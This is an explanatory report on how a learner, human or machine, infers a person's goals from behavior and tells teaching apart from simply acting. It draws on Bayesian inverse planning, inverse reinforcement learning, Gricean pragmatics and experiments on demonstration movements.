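# Inferring from behavior whether a person is teaching or simply acting

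## How an observer works back from actions to goals

Psychologists, roboticists and machine-learning researchers all study how an observer can infer a person's goals from behavior. People do this all day, and engineers want machines to do it too, because a machine that learns by watching does not need a programmer to write down in advance everything the person cares about. The demonstrator is the person being watched, whether or not they mean to teach. The learner is the person or machine that watches and infers what the demonstrator wants or knows.

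The inference gets harder when the demonstrator knows someone is watching. In *Showing versus Doing* (2026, first presented at a 2016 conference), Ho, Littman and colleagues give the example of cooking a chicken. A cook who only wants dinner works quickly and keeps the raw meat away from other food. A cook who wants a beginner to understand might deliberately wash their hands thoroughly in plain view. The cooks share a goal but behave differently, so an observer who mistakes one for the other can misjudge how much each part of the job matters.

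Even without an audience, behavior rarely has only one explanation. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be taking an erratic route to the place she was always going, she may have changed her mind, or she may have just posted a letter and be hurrying to her next errand. Baker and colleagues propose that observers have a rough model of how a person with a given goal would plan, and run it in reverse to infer the goal from the actions. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, call a model that predicts actions from goals and beliefs a forward model, and one that infers goals and beliefs from actions an inverse model.

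People begin inferring goals from actions in infancy. In experiments that Baker and colleagues review, six-month-olds interpreted simple hand movements as aimed at a goal, and infants under a year old did the same with flat shapes moving on a screen. Baker and colleagues showed adults animated figures moving through small mazes and asked where the figures were heading. A model that worked back from the movements to a goal, assuming the figures planned approximately rationally, predicted the adults' answers well, at least in displays this simple.

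### A walk on the pavement

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives a small numerical example of this reasoning. A walker can reach a destination over grass or along a pavement. The walker knows whether the grass is allowed. The learner knows only that the pavement is always allowed, and assigns a probability of 1/2 to the grass being allowed. If the grass is forbidden, the walker always takes the pavement. If it is allowed, both routes are equally good, and a walker who only wants to arrive takes each half the time.

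The learner now sees one walk, on the pavement. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the learner should assign to "allowed" afterwards:

P(allowed | pavement) = P(allowed) × P(pavement | allowed) ÷ [P(allowed) × P(pavement | allowed) + P(forbidden) × P(pavement | forbidden)]

The vertical bar means "given". With the walker's numbers, the result is (1/2 × 1/2) ÷ (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

Counting walkers in 200 imaginary parks gives the same answer. Each park has one walker, and half of the parks allow walking on the grass. All 100 walkers in the parks that forbid it take the pavement, as do 50 of the walkers in the parks that allow it. So 50 of the 150 people on pavements, or one third, are in parks that allow walking on the grass.

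The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) explains a shorter form of the rule that uses odds. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as likely the evidence is under one hypothesis as under the other. A walk on the pavement is half as likely if the grass is allowed as if it is forbidden, so even odds that it is allowed become 1 to 2. A learner who started out 90 percent sure that the grass was allowed would go from 9 to 1 down to 4.5 to 1, or about 82 percent. The two learners see the same walk but reach different conclusions because they started with different beliefs. If the walker had stepped on the grass, both learners would be certain that it was allowed, since nobody in the example walks on forbidden grass.

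### From wants to probabilities

To apply Bayes' rule, the learner has to predict what the walker would do under each possibility. The prediction usually comes from a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number for how much the demonstrator wants it. The learner in the park is choosing between two reward functions. One gives both routes 0, and the other gives the pavement 0 and the grass, say, −2. When a task takes several steps, the value of an action includes the later rewards it leads to as well as the immediate one.

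A demonstrator who always picked the highest number would be easy to predict, but real people slip, hesitate and have reasons that an observer does not know about. Most researchers therefore use a noisily rational model, in which better actions are more likely and worse ones remain possible. The probability of an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value)

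β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the demonstrator chooses at random. At β = 1, an action worth one point more than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and an action worth two points more is about 7.4 times as likely. As β grows, the demonstrator becomes nearly certain to choose the best action. The model is also called Boltzmann rationality, softmax and, among economists, multinomial logit.

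When the grass is allowed, both routes have equal value, so the walker takes each half the time at any β. If crossing forbidden grass carries a penalty of two points, the walker would still cross it about 12 percent of the time at β = 1, but only about 1 time in 22,000 at β = 5. Always avoiding forbidden grass is the limiting case of a very rational walker. At β = 1, one walk on the pavement would leave the probability of "allowed" at 0.36, instead of 0.33 in that limiting case.

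Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and computer scientists independently developed closely related formulas but interpreted the randomness in people's choices differently. In the economists' version, the chooser always picks the best option, and the choice looks random only because the observer cannot see everything that matters to the chooser. An early machine-learning version treats the same randomness as error.

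Neither reading covers people who depart from the model in a consistent direction. Ho and Griffiths state that the assumption of human rationality is false, and cite the biases that Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others have documented since the 1970s. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) points out that a single β handles such biases badly because it treats every departure from the reward as uniform noise. Teaching raises the same difficulty. A walker who picks the grass more often because somebody is watching favors it for a reason and is not choosing more randomly, and no value of β reproduces that preference when the two routes have equal value.

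### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of a given reward as it can. This works for chess, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, but less well for scrambling an egg, where the right reward is unclear. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the program instead starts from demonstrations and looks for a reward function that would explain them.

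A typical method starts with a guess at the reward function and works out how a noisily rational demonstrator with those rewards would behave. It then compares that behavior with the demonstrations, adjusts the rewards to reduce the difference, and repeats. Rawat and Rust report that one such method, applied to taxi routes in Pittsburgh, correctly predicted nearly 80 percent of the paths held back for testing. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where engineers used 110 million trips to fit a reward function with 360 million parameters. The fitted function improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

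In 2007 Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced a Bayesian version of the method, which assigns a probability to every candidate reward function instead of choosing one. The pavement calculation is a small example, with two candidates and one observed action. For a longer demonstration, the learner multiplies the probabilities of the steps to get the probability of the whole path, then applies Bayes' rule in the same way.

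More data does not always settle what a person's goal is. For example, adding ten points to both of the walker's routes would not change the walker's behavior. Rawat and Rust explain that choices reveal only differences in value, so many reward functions can fit the same behavior perfectly and still predict different behavior once the surroundings change. Researchers get around this by making extra assumptions about the rewards or the demonstrator. Ho and colleagues observe that inverse reinforcement learning typically takes for granted that the expert is only doing the task and is not trying to show anyone how to do it.

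### A walker who wants to be understood

Suppose the walker knows that the learner is watching and wants the learner to find out whether the grass is allowed. If it is, the two routes are no longer equally good. Walking on the grass shows the learner that it is allowed, while walking on the pavement makes the learner more likely to think it is forbidden. A walker with this aim takes the grass three quarters of the time when it is allowed, and still keeps to the pavement when the grass is forbidden.

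In the original figure by Milli and Dragan, the teaching walker always takes the grass when it is allowed. A simple rule in the same paper gives a softer number, three quarters. The teacher chooses each action with a probability proportional to how strongly a learner who suspects no teaching would believe the truth after seeing it. Such a learner gives "allowed" a probability of 1 after a walk on the grass and 1/3 after a walk on the pavement. The ratio is 3 to 1, so the teacher takes the grass three times in four. Ho and colleagues add an exponent for how hard the teacher tries. Squaring the two beliefs gives a ratio of 9 to 1, so the teacher takes the grass nine times in ten. With a very large exponent, the teacher takes it virtually every time, as in the original figure.

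A demonstrator can also care about both the task and the audience. In their comparison with real people, Milli and Dragan model a teacher who receives the ordinary reward plus a bonus for any rise in the learner's belief in the true reward function. When the routes are otherwise equal and β = 1, a bonus of about 1.65 points for a full unit of belief produces the same three-quarters probability.

A learner who expects teaching draws a different conclusion when the walker stays on the pavement. Among the 200 parks, 100 walkers in the parks that forbid walking on the grass take the pavement, as before, but only 25 in the parks that allow it do. The probability that grass is allowed is now 25/125, or 1/5. It is this low because a teacher in a park that allowed grass would probably have walked on it. With the unsoftened numbers, the probability would drop to zero. Bayes' rule can never raise a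 probability from zero, so a single careless walk on the pavement would permanently convince the learner that grass is forbidden.

### The four roles

The four roles in this research are the two ways of walking and the two ways of interpreting a walk. A demonstrator's stance is either literal or pedagogic.

| Role | Definition | In the grass example |
|---|---|---|
| Literal demonstrator | Acts only to achieve the task and ignores what an observer will conclude | Takes allowed grass half the time |
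| Pedagogic demonstrator | Chooses actions partly or wholly for what a learner will infer from them | Takes allowed grass three quarters of the time |
| Literal learner | Interprets every action as that of a literal demonstrator | After one walk on the pavement, gives "allowed" 1/3 |
| Pragmatic learner | Interprets every action as that of a pedagogic demonstrator | After one walk on the pavement, gives "allowed" 1/5 |

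Terms vary between papers. Milli and Dragan, who write about robots, call the pragmatic learner a "pedagogic robot" and mention "pragmatic" as the alternative.

A pragmatic learner has an advantage when the demonstrator is in fact teaching. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that a literal learner's belief has an upper limit whenever an action is the only best one under one goal and one of several equally good ones under another. Taking the pavement is such an action, because it is the only good route if the grass is forbidden and one of two if the grass is allowed. Starting from even odds, the literal learner's belief in "forbidden" can therefore reach at most 2/3 after one walk, however rational the walker is. A literal learner who began with less than 1/3 on "forbidden" would still think "allowed" more likely after watching the walker avoid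 the grass. The pragmatic learner gets from even odds to 4/5 on the same evidence. In the block-stacking task that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac analyze, where the person loses nothing by signaling, the pragmatic learner approaches certainty after one move by a highly rational person.

The gain depends on the learner correctly assuming the walker's stance. If a literal walker takes the pavement, the right probability is 1/3. A pragmatic learner's 1/5 is overconfident because the learner reads a message into a route that the walker chose effectively at random. If the walker is pedagogic, 1/5 is right, and a literal learner who arrives at 1/3 ignores part of the evidence. Milli and Dragan describe the first inference as too strong and the second as too weak.

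A person's route along a pavement doesn't show whether they are teaching or simply acting, but the right conclusion about their goal depends on which they are doing. The learner can assume one or the other, but the risk depends on which it assumes. Under Milli and Dragan's assumptions, pairing a pragmatic learner (which assumes the person is teaching) with a literal demonstrator (who is simply acting) never works better than any of the other three pairings. Alternatively, the learner can treat both the goal and whether the person is teaching as unknown, and infer them together.

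## What separates teaching from other behavior meant to be seen

Teachers choose actions based on what a learner will infer from them. Some musicians, cheats and people carrying a table together also choose actions based on what an observer will infer. They differ in what they want the observer to believe and in whether they want the observer to notice that they are trying to influence that belief.

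Suppose walking on the grass in a park is allowed, and a learner watches three people cross it. Anna is going home and doesn't know anyone is there, so her walk is informative only by accident. Ben crosses so that the learner will find out that walking on the grass is allowed, but he hopes the learner won't notice that this is his reason. He has an informative intention, which is the aim of changing what an observer believes. Carla has the same aim as Ben, but she catches the learner's eye first so that they both know she is showing something. She has a communicative intention, which adds the aim of having the observer recognize the attempt. The learner discovers the same fact from all three.

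### Informing and communicating

The philosopher Paul Grice began the modern discussion of this difference in *Meaning* (1957), where he asked what a person must intend to mean something by an action. Wanting to produce a belief is not enough. Someone might leave another man's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect him, but leaving the handkerchief is not a way of telling the detective anything. Grice therefore added that the person must also intend the audience to recognize the intention.

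Grice then added that a person means something by an action only if the audience's recognition of the person's intention is supposed to help produce the belief. A husband who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man will grow suspicious even if he found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene will persuade him only if he thinks the artist is trying to inform him and not just doodling.

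Carla's walk resembles the photograph, since anyone's walk on the grass proves that it is allowed. A walker who stays on the pavement to warn the learner off forbidden grass is closer to the drawing. After that walk, the pragmatic learner's confidence is 4/5 and the literal learner's is 2/3, and the difference comes entirely from treating the walk as a lesson.

Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Relevance* (first published in 1986), keep Grice's first two conditions and drop the third. They call a fact "manifest" to a person if, roughly, the person could notice it or work it out. They define an informative intention as the aim of making certain things manifest, or more manifest, to an audience. A communicative intention is the aim of making it manifest to both sides that the communicator has that informative intention.

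Their example of the first without the second is Mary, who leaves the pieces of a broken hair-drier lying around so that Peter will see that she would like him to mend it. She is happy for Peter to guess what she is doing, but doesn't want the two of them to acknowledge it openly. If she asked, Peter would have to grant or refuse the request. Because she hasn't asked, he can ignore the pieces without rebuffing her, and she owes him nothing if he mends the hair-drier.

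In *Beyond Speaker's Meaning* (Croatian Journal of Philosophy, 2015), Sperber and Wilson explain why they dropped Grice's third condition. They imagine a person with a bandaged leg who is asked whether it is bandaged and responds by gradually lifting a long skirt. At first the observer sees only a scrap of cloth and has to trust the person. As the skirt rises, the observer relies less on trust and more on sight, but there is no point at which meaning something becomes showing it. If even a tiny contribution from recognizing the person's intention counted as meaning, most showing would count too, and Grice's distinction between the two would disappear.

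Their broader definition suits demonstrations better. A learner who watches a knot hold can see that the method works, whatever the demonstrator intended, and it would be odd to exclude the lesson for that reason. We can then define teaching by action as acting at least partly so that a learner comes to believe something the demonstrator thinks is true about how to do a task or what matters in it. By this definition, Ben and Carla are both teaching, though Ben does so covertly.

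### Whether observers take intentions into account

These distinctions matter to a learner only if the same movement supports different conclusions depending on the intention behind it. In *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, Bohn and Frank (2025) tested whether people interpret movements this way in six online experiments with 231 English-speaking adults in the United States. A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One table held a single unfamiliar object, A, and the other held another A and a different object, B. The animal turned to the table with two objects and asked for one of them, usually with a made-up word such as "dax", and the participant clicked on the object they thought it wanted.

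An animal that wanted A could have made this clear by turning to the table with only A on it, so turning to the other table suggests that it wanted B. Linguists call this a pragmatic inference, in which the listener considers what the speaker could have said or done instead. A pragmatic learner reasons the same way about a walker who could have stepped on the grass.

In the first experiment, 57 people chose B between 77 and 81 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Whether the animal spoke, pointed or only looked made no reliable difference. Another 44 people, who each saw only one kind of request, chose B 78 to 80 percent of the time. The next experiment varied what the animal knew. Its 40 participants chose B 67 percent of the time when the animal could see both tables, but only 51 percent when a barrier hid the table with the single A, and 45 percent when the single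 A appeared only after the request.

In each of the last three experiments, 30 participants saw the animal turn as part of its request in some trials and for another reason in others.

| Other reason for turning | Chose B when the animal turned for this reason | Chose B when turning was part of the request | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second animal said "hi" | 64% | 75% | No |
| A bell rang | 59% | 74% | No, but close |
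| A tornado spun the animal around | 53% | 80% | Yes |

Bohn and Frank conclude that listeners draw the inference only when they think the movement was intentional. The tornado result supports this, since people clearly discount an accidental movement. But an animal in a tornado isn't acting at all, so the bell is the closest comparison to teaching and acting. An animal that turns toward a bell does so on purpose, for an ordinary reason, as Anna does when she walks home. The bell results lean toward the same conclusion, but it remains uncertain how far people discount a deliberate movement that wasn't meant for them.

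### Signaling that one is signaling

An open teacher also has to get the learner to recognize the intention to teach. Speech makes this easy because people rarely produce sentences by accident, but a movement can be mistaken for an ordinary action. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) designed a game around this difficulty in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*. Two players each moved a stick figure around a box of four colored squares. They could see each other's movements but not the colors in each other's box. They scored a point if they finished on the same color. They had no other contact, so any message had to be a movement that could also have been just a way of getting from one square to another.

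Seven of 12 pairs managed to communicate. Most of the successful pairs began by settling on a default color, often red, without exchanging any signals. A player who had no red square then did something pointless, such as moving back and forth along one side of the box. The partner eventually took this to mean "no red", and the pair went on to build signals for the other colors. In a second version, the experimenters made sure that the color of the last successful round was never available to both players in the next. A default color was no longer much use by itself, and only two of 12 pairs succeeded.

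Scott-Phillips and colleagues counted an unbroken, repetitive movement in two successive rounds as an attempt to show that a movement was a signal. Players in 17 of the 24 pairs made such an attempt, and the partner caught on in nine of those pairs. This included all six pairs that already had a default color, but only three of the other 11. The players chose their own strategies, so the pairs with a default color may simply have been better at coordinating. Still, the players' accounts suggest that the default helped because a player who expected the partner to go straight to red could see that a detour was deliberate. Similarly, a learner needs some idea of how a person simply doing the task would act before a departure from that behavior can look like a message.

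In *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014) equate signaling that one is signaling with expressing a communicative intention, and argue that probably only humans can do it.

### Messages carried by ordinary movements

The back-and-forth movements in the game didn't help anyone reach a square. In daily life, people more often communicate through the way they make a movement that they have to make anyway, which researchers call sensorimotor communication. Someone carrying a table can push it slightly to one side to show a partner where it is going, and a volleyball player can exaggerate a pass so that teammates see its direction early. Pointing only communicates, whereas the push also moves the table. *Informing, Coordinating, and Performing* (Vesper and Sevdalis, 2020) describes an experiment in which pianists playing duets lifted their fingers higher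 when they couldn't fully hear each other. The higher movements helped them stay in time while they kept playing the notes.

Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, model this as a trade-off in which the person weighs how far a movement departs from the most efficient one against how much the departure helps an observer tell which action is under way. In their simulation of reaching left or right, most of the exaggeration came early, while the two movements still looked alike, and largely faded by the end.

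Pezzulo and colleagues say that the person has a "communicative goal" of changing a partner's belief but only sometimes wants the partner to know that the signal is intentional. In Sperber and Wilson's terms, the communicative goal is an informative intention.

### Five hard cases

Milli and Dragan's formal teacher earns a bonus for bringing the learner closer to the truth. The table compares this teacher with five people whose behavior resembles teaching.

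| Case | Informative intention | Communicative intention | Fits the formal definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert slows down so that an apprentice will pick up the method unawares | Yes | No | Yes |
| A partner exaggerates a reach to coordinate a joint lift | Yes, about the next movement | Sometimes | Yes, if the unknown is the partner's immediate goal |
| A performer wants admiration | Often, about the performer's skill | Not necessarily | Not as a teacher of the task |
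| A deceiver demonstrates a false method | Yes, about something false | Yes | No |
| A parent ties a child's shoe to get it tied and to teach | Yes | Usually | Yes |

The expert is the closest match to the teacher in the simplest formal model, because the apprentice, like the learner in that model, does not suspect that anyone is teaching. Someone who uses the word "teaching" only for open instruction will disagree that the expert is teaching.

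The partner in the joint lift also fits the mathematics, because the exaggerated reach raises the other person's belief in the true goal. But it is less like teaching in the everyday sense, because the information is useless once the table is down. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Communication in Action* that showing differs from doing only when there is something to convey beyond the immediate activity. Otherwise the best demonstration is to do the task and let the observer copy it.

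A performer may be trying to change what observers believe about the performer rather than about the task. Ho and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who lets go of the handlebars to show a friend that she can balance without them. They also extend their account to people who ask very technical questions at a seminar to look clever. The same equations would describe such people if the bonus were for beliefs about their skill or intellect. Other performers mainly want to move an audience, and a bonus for changing beliefs describes them poorly. An observer who mistakes either kind of performer for a teacher may think the flourishes are part of the method.

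A deceiver has both intentions, wanting the learner to see a lesson and to trust it, but the formal definition excludes deception because its content is false. Suppose a walker knows that the grass is allowed but wants it to stay empty. Reversing the sign of the 1.65-point bonus from the earlier example makes this walker take the grass one time in four instead of three times in four. When the walker keeps to the pavement, a pragmatic learner, who expects to be taught, ends up further from the truth than a literal one. A feint in sport also deceives, but without communicative intention, because it works only while the opponent takes it for an ordinary movement.

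The parent is the typical case. Ho and colleagues use almost the same example, of a father who wants his daughter's shoes tied and also wants her to learn how. They call the first goal instrumental and the second belief-directed. The instrumental goal is what this report calls world-directed, because it concerns the shoes, while the belief-directed goal concerns what the daughter thinks. A parent who is late for school may prioritize the first goal and tie the shoes at nearly normal speed.

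### Teaching by degrees

The parent's hurry shows why stance is better treated as a matter of degree than as a choice between acting and teaching. In the park, with β = 1 and the two routes otherwise equal, a bonus of 1 point per full unit of belief raises the walker's chance of taking allowed grass from 50 to 66 percent, and a bonus of 3 points raises it to 88 percent, with no particular value at which acting becomes teaching.

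Ordinary goals can also conflict with teaching. Suppose the walker's shoes leak, which the learner doesn't know, so the walker loses one point by crossing the grass. The walker would cross 27 percent of the time without a motive to teach, and 52 percent of the time with the 1.65-point bonus. A walker with dry shoes and the same bonus is no more motivated to teach, but would cross 75 percent of the time because they don't lose that point.

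Openness comes in degrees too. Sperber and Wilson describe Mary yawning to let Peter know she is tired, while hoping the yawn looks natural. She does it so badly that her intention becomes obvious to both of them. Sperber and Wilson are willing to call this unintended communication. Similarly, an expert who exaggerates slowing down can turn a covert lesson into an open one.

### Which intention the formal models describe

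Most formal models of teaching describe an informative intention. Ho and colleagues introduce communicative demonstrations as resting on a shared understanding that the actor means to convey something, but the demonstrator in their main model only plans its effects on the beliefs of a literal learner, who never suspects that it means to convey anything. Their pragmatic learner can infer that the demonstrator wants to inform, but the demonstrator doesn't act to prompt that inference. They leave signaling that one is signaling as an extension of the model. Under their main model, Ben and Carla would cross the grass equally often, and Carla would have no reason to catch the learner's eye.

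The model in *I Know You Know I'm Signaling*, by Royka, Schouwstra and colleagues, is an exception. In it, an observer decides whether a movement has a practical goal or a communicative one. A person with a practical goal always takes the shortest path, while a naive signaler is equally likely to make any of four movements. If only one of the four is an efficient route to a practical goal, an observer who starts from even odds puts the probability of a communicative goal at 1/5 after seeing that movement and at 1 after seeing any of the others. A signaler who anticipates this will favor the other three, because they make the intention to communicate easy to recognize.

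Royka and colleagues tested the prediction with 78 people who steered a robot arm to press buttons in the top half of a screen and occasionally had to alert a partner through the arm's movements alone. The participants made 69 percent of their signals entirely in the bottom half, where there were no buttons and a movement would be hard to mistake for an attempt to press one. The partner was imaginary and gave no feedback, so the participants weren't choosing movements because they had worked before.

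## How people act when they are showing

A learner can tell whether someone is teaching only if teaching changes what the person does. Researchers have looked for these changes in the routes people take through simple computer games, and in the size, speed and timing of their hand movements. The games allow a more precise test because a formal model predicts which detours a teacher should make.

### Planning what the learner will believe

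Ho and colleagues call the model belief-directed planning. In *Communication in Action*, they build it up from a person who isn't teaching at all.

An ordinary planner, or literal demonstrator, is noisily rational, which means they tend to choose better actions but don't always do so. They value later rewards slightly less than immediate ones and have a small chance of making a completely random move.

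The next part of the model is a literal learner, who applies Bayes' rule after each move as if an ordinary planner had made it. If chance affects a move's outcome, the learner also considers how likely that outcome was under each possibility.

The teaching demonstrator knows how this learner reasons. The demonstrator can therefore predict both where an action leads and what the learner will believe afterward, and plans a course through the two together. In *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) give each move this reward:

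r′ = r + κ × (learner's belief in the truth after the move − learner's belief in the truth before it)

Here r is the ordinary task reward, and κ (kappa) is the number of points a full unit of belief is worth to the demonstrator. This is the bonus from the earlier examples. At κ = 0, the demonstrator is an ordinary planner. Milli and Dragan adopted this formula.

In the park, κ was 1.65. Walking on allowed grass raises the learner's belief in "allowed" from 1/2 to 1, which gains the walker 0.825 points. Walking on the pavement lowers it from 1/2 to 1/3, which loses the walker 0.275 points. At β = 1, this 1.1-point gap leads the walker to take the grass three times in four.

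Suppose the walk has a second stretch with the same choice. If the walker took the grass on the first stretch, the learner is already certain and there is nothing left to teach, so the walker goes back to taking each route half the time. If the walker took the pavement, the learner's belief is 1/3. Walking on the grass would raise it to 1, and staying on the pavement would lower it to 1/5, so the walker takes the grass about 79 percent of the time. A teacher's choice therefore depends on what the learner has already seen, whereas an ordinary planner would take each route half the time on the second stretch regardless of what happened on the first.

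Ho and colleagues use the model to work out what a well-planned demonstration would look like, and then compare it with what people do. They do not claim that people do this arithmetic in their heads.

### Safe and dangerous colors

In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, 59 people moved a marker across a small grid to one of three possible goals. Some only had to get there, while others had to show a partner where the reward was. The people who were showing took a route that made little sense for the other goals on an average of 1.82 trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for the people who were only doing the task, even though arriving at a goal already reveals it.

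People who were showing also zigzagged more often than those simply acting on the way to the goal in the lower right corner, where the model had predicted no difference. Ho and colleagues suggest that they were trying to look as if they were heading straight for it.

The next experiment, Experiment 1a in *Communication in Action*, is the main test of the model. It had 58 participants, half of them doing and half showing. Each crossed a grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. White tiles were worth 0 points, while orange, purple and blue tiles could each be safe (0 points) or dangerous (−2 points). This made eight possible reward functions, and every participant played one round with each.

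All participants knew which colors were safe and earned two cents per point. The showing group also knew that someone else would watch their route without seeing the points, then use what they had learned on a different grid. The experimenters promised to add the watcher's points to the demonstrator's bonus.

People who were doing the task mostly took efficient routes. Those who were showing wandered over the safe colors and often went back and forth where two safe colors met. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for those who were doing. Once they had reached a colored tile, 87 percent of their visits were to colored tiles, compared with 82 percent for the doing group. They also visited a greater variety of colors. Ho and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero if all the colored tiles a person visits are the same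 color and rises as the visits are spread more evenly across colors. Entropy averaged 0.50 for showing and 0.39 for doing.

Variety helps a learner for the same reason it helps in teaching by example. Ho and colleagues point out that 2, 2, 2 and 2, 18, 202 are both lists of even numbers, but someone who saw the first list would probably think the lesson was about the number 2. Similarly, a learner who sees a route over only orange tiles still has to guess about the purple ones.

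The two groups won about the same number of points. Extra steps and safe tiles carried no penalty in this game, so we can't tell from this result how much people will give up to teach.

### Testing the model against ordinary planning

To check whether people in the showing group were simply more careless or more playful, Ho and colleagues fitted two models to each person's routes. One was an ordinary planner, with as much randomness as the data required. The other was the belief-directed planner, which includes the ordinary one as a special case. Because the larger model can never fit worse, they used a likelihood-ratio test to check whether it fit better by more than its extra flexibility would explain.

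If the extra parts of the model added nothing, the test statistic for each group of 29 people would be about 87. It was 101 in the doing group, which is well within the range of chance (p = .15), so the test did not reject ordinary planning. It was 392 in the showing group, and a value that high would occur by chance with a probability below 10⁻³⁹. More randomness could not explain the showing group's routes, because the ordinary planning model already allowed for random behavior.

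In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues tested the same routes separately for each of the eight reward functions. They could reject ordinary planning for seven of the eight when people were showing, but for only one when people were doing the task.

The fitted value of κ averaged 5.3 for showing and 2.6 for doing. The 2.6 is not good evidence that people were teaching when doing, because an ordinary planner with no κ described their behavior about as well. In the model, the learner starts with a belief of 1/8 in the true reward function, so even a perfect lesson can raise that belief by only 7/8. A demonstrator with the average κ for showing would therefore give up at most about 4.6 points for the whole lesson, slightly more than they would lose by stepping on two dangerous tiles.

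### Risky jumps

Teachers often need to show how something works as well as what is good or bad. In Experiment 2 of *Communication in Action*, 80 people crossed a grid to a goal worth 50 points. They lost one point for each step and ten for each red tile. Stepping off a green "jumper" tile could carry a person over the next tile. Strong jumper tiles did this three times in four and weak ones one time in four, but both kinds looked the same.

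The participants knew in each round whether their jumpers were strong or weak. The 41 people in the showing group also knew that a partner would watch them and then say which kind they had. They would win 50 points if the partner was right and lose 50 if wrong.

A person can teach the answer by jumping repeatedly, so that the partner can count the successes. They can also jump where failing would land them on a red tile, because people normally take that risk only if they expect to clear the tile.

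Suppose going around a red tile takes four extra steps and so loses four points. Trying to jump over it loses 2.5 points on average with strong jumpers and 7.5 with weak ones, so jumping is better than the detour only if the jumpers are strong. At β = 1, an ordinary planner would try the jump about 82 percent of the time with strong jumpers and 3 percent of the time with weak ones. Seeing someone try it therefore multiplies the odds that the jumpers are strong by about 28.

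Even a failed attempt is useful. A failure is three times as likely with weak jumpers, so it divides the odds of "strong" by three, but a learner who started from even odds would still favor "strong" by about 9 to 1. A learner who counted only successes and failures would instead favor "weak" by 3 to 1.

Ho and colleagues simulated teachers who expected one of these two learners. Both kinds of teacher jumped more often than an ordinary planner. Only the teachers who expected the learner to think about intentions took more risky jumps.

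People in the showing group made about 0.7 more jumps per round than people in the doing group, and the odds that any given jump was risky were about 2.7 times as high. Each of these jumps could lose them ten points, whereas detours in the color game carried no penalty. That loss was still small compared with the 50 points that depended on the partner's answer.

In this experiment, the likelihood-ratio test rejected ordinary planning for both groups. If the larger model had added nothing, the statistic would have averaged about 3 per person. It averaged about 4.5 for the doing group and 32 for the showing group. People with no one to teach therefore also departed from ordinary planning, though far less than those who were showing. A learner who treated every such departure as teaching would mistake some people who were only trying to reach the goal for teachers.

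### Everyday actions

A grid records only where people go, but someone pouring a glass of water for a learner may teach through how they move. Trujillo, Simanova and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative intent modulates production and comprehension of actions and gestures*, recorded 40 people doing 31 simple tasks, such as pouring water, taking the cap off a pen and putting an apple in a bowl. Each person did every task once with the real objects and once as a gesture, pretending to use the objects without touching them. A motion-tracking camera recorded the movement of their joints.

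All participants believed that a woman in the next room was watching them through a camera. The experimenters told half of them that she was learning their actions, and the other half that she was learning how the experiment was set up. They told neither group to communicate. This makes the comparison unusually close to the one between teaching and acting, because both groups thought they had an audience but only one thought the audience was learning from their movements.

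The table gives the average increase in the group whose actions the woman was supposedly learning. All increases except the one for looking at the camera are in standard deviations, which measure how much people typically differed on the same task.

| Measure | Real actions | Gestures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the camera | +4 percentage points | +7 percentage points |
| Distance the hands traveled | +0.21 | +0.24 |
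| Greatest height of the hands | +0.16 | +0.36 |
| Number of separate small movements | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Total duration | +0.15 | +0.22 |
| Peak speed | +0.11 (not reliable) | +0.31 |
| Time spent holding still | No reliable change | +0.12 (not reliable) |

The group with a learner made larger movements with more parts and took slightly longer, but the differences were small. The distance the hands traveled differed by 0.21 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cutoff on that distance would sort about 54 percent of real actions into the right group, compared with 50 percent by guessing. Combining distance, height, number of movements and duration would raise this to only about 57 percent, even if the four measures were independent. Trujillo and colleagues note that some people in each group behaved more like the other group.

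The evidence is also less certain than the number of recordings suggests, because the statistical analysis allowed for differences between tasks but not between people. Someone who habitually makes large gestures contributes 31 large gestures, and the analysis counts each one as separate evidence.

### Playing a melody for a student

Comparing people with themselves avoids part of this problem. McEllin, Knoblich and Sebanz (2018) did this with a virtual xylophone in *Distinct kinematic markers of demonstration and joint action coordination?* They projected ten keys onto a table, and participants struck the keys with a mallet that had a motion sensor on its head.

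McEllin's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, describes the experiments in full. Twelve people each learned four short melodies. They played each melody while a student faced the wall and couldn't hear it, then played it for the student, who tried to repeat it. They lifted the mallet higher between keys when playing for the student.

On its own, this looks like a sign of teaching, but McEllin and colleagues also ran two experiments in which the player had to keep time with a partner instead of teaching a student. In one, the partner didn't know the melody, and in the other, the partner had practiced it too. Each experiment had 12 new pairs. The table compares each player's movements with how the same player moved when playing alone.

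| Situation | Height of the mallet | Speed going up | Speed coming down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playing for a student | Higher | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Keeping time with a partner who didn't know the melody | Higher | Slower | Slower |
| Keeping time with a partner who knew the melody | Higher | No reliable change | Slower |

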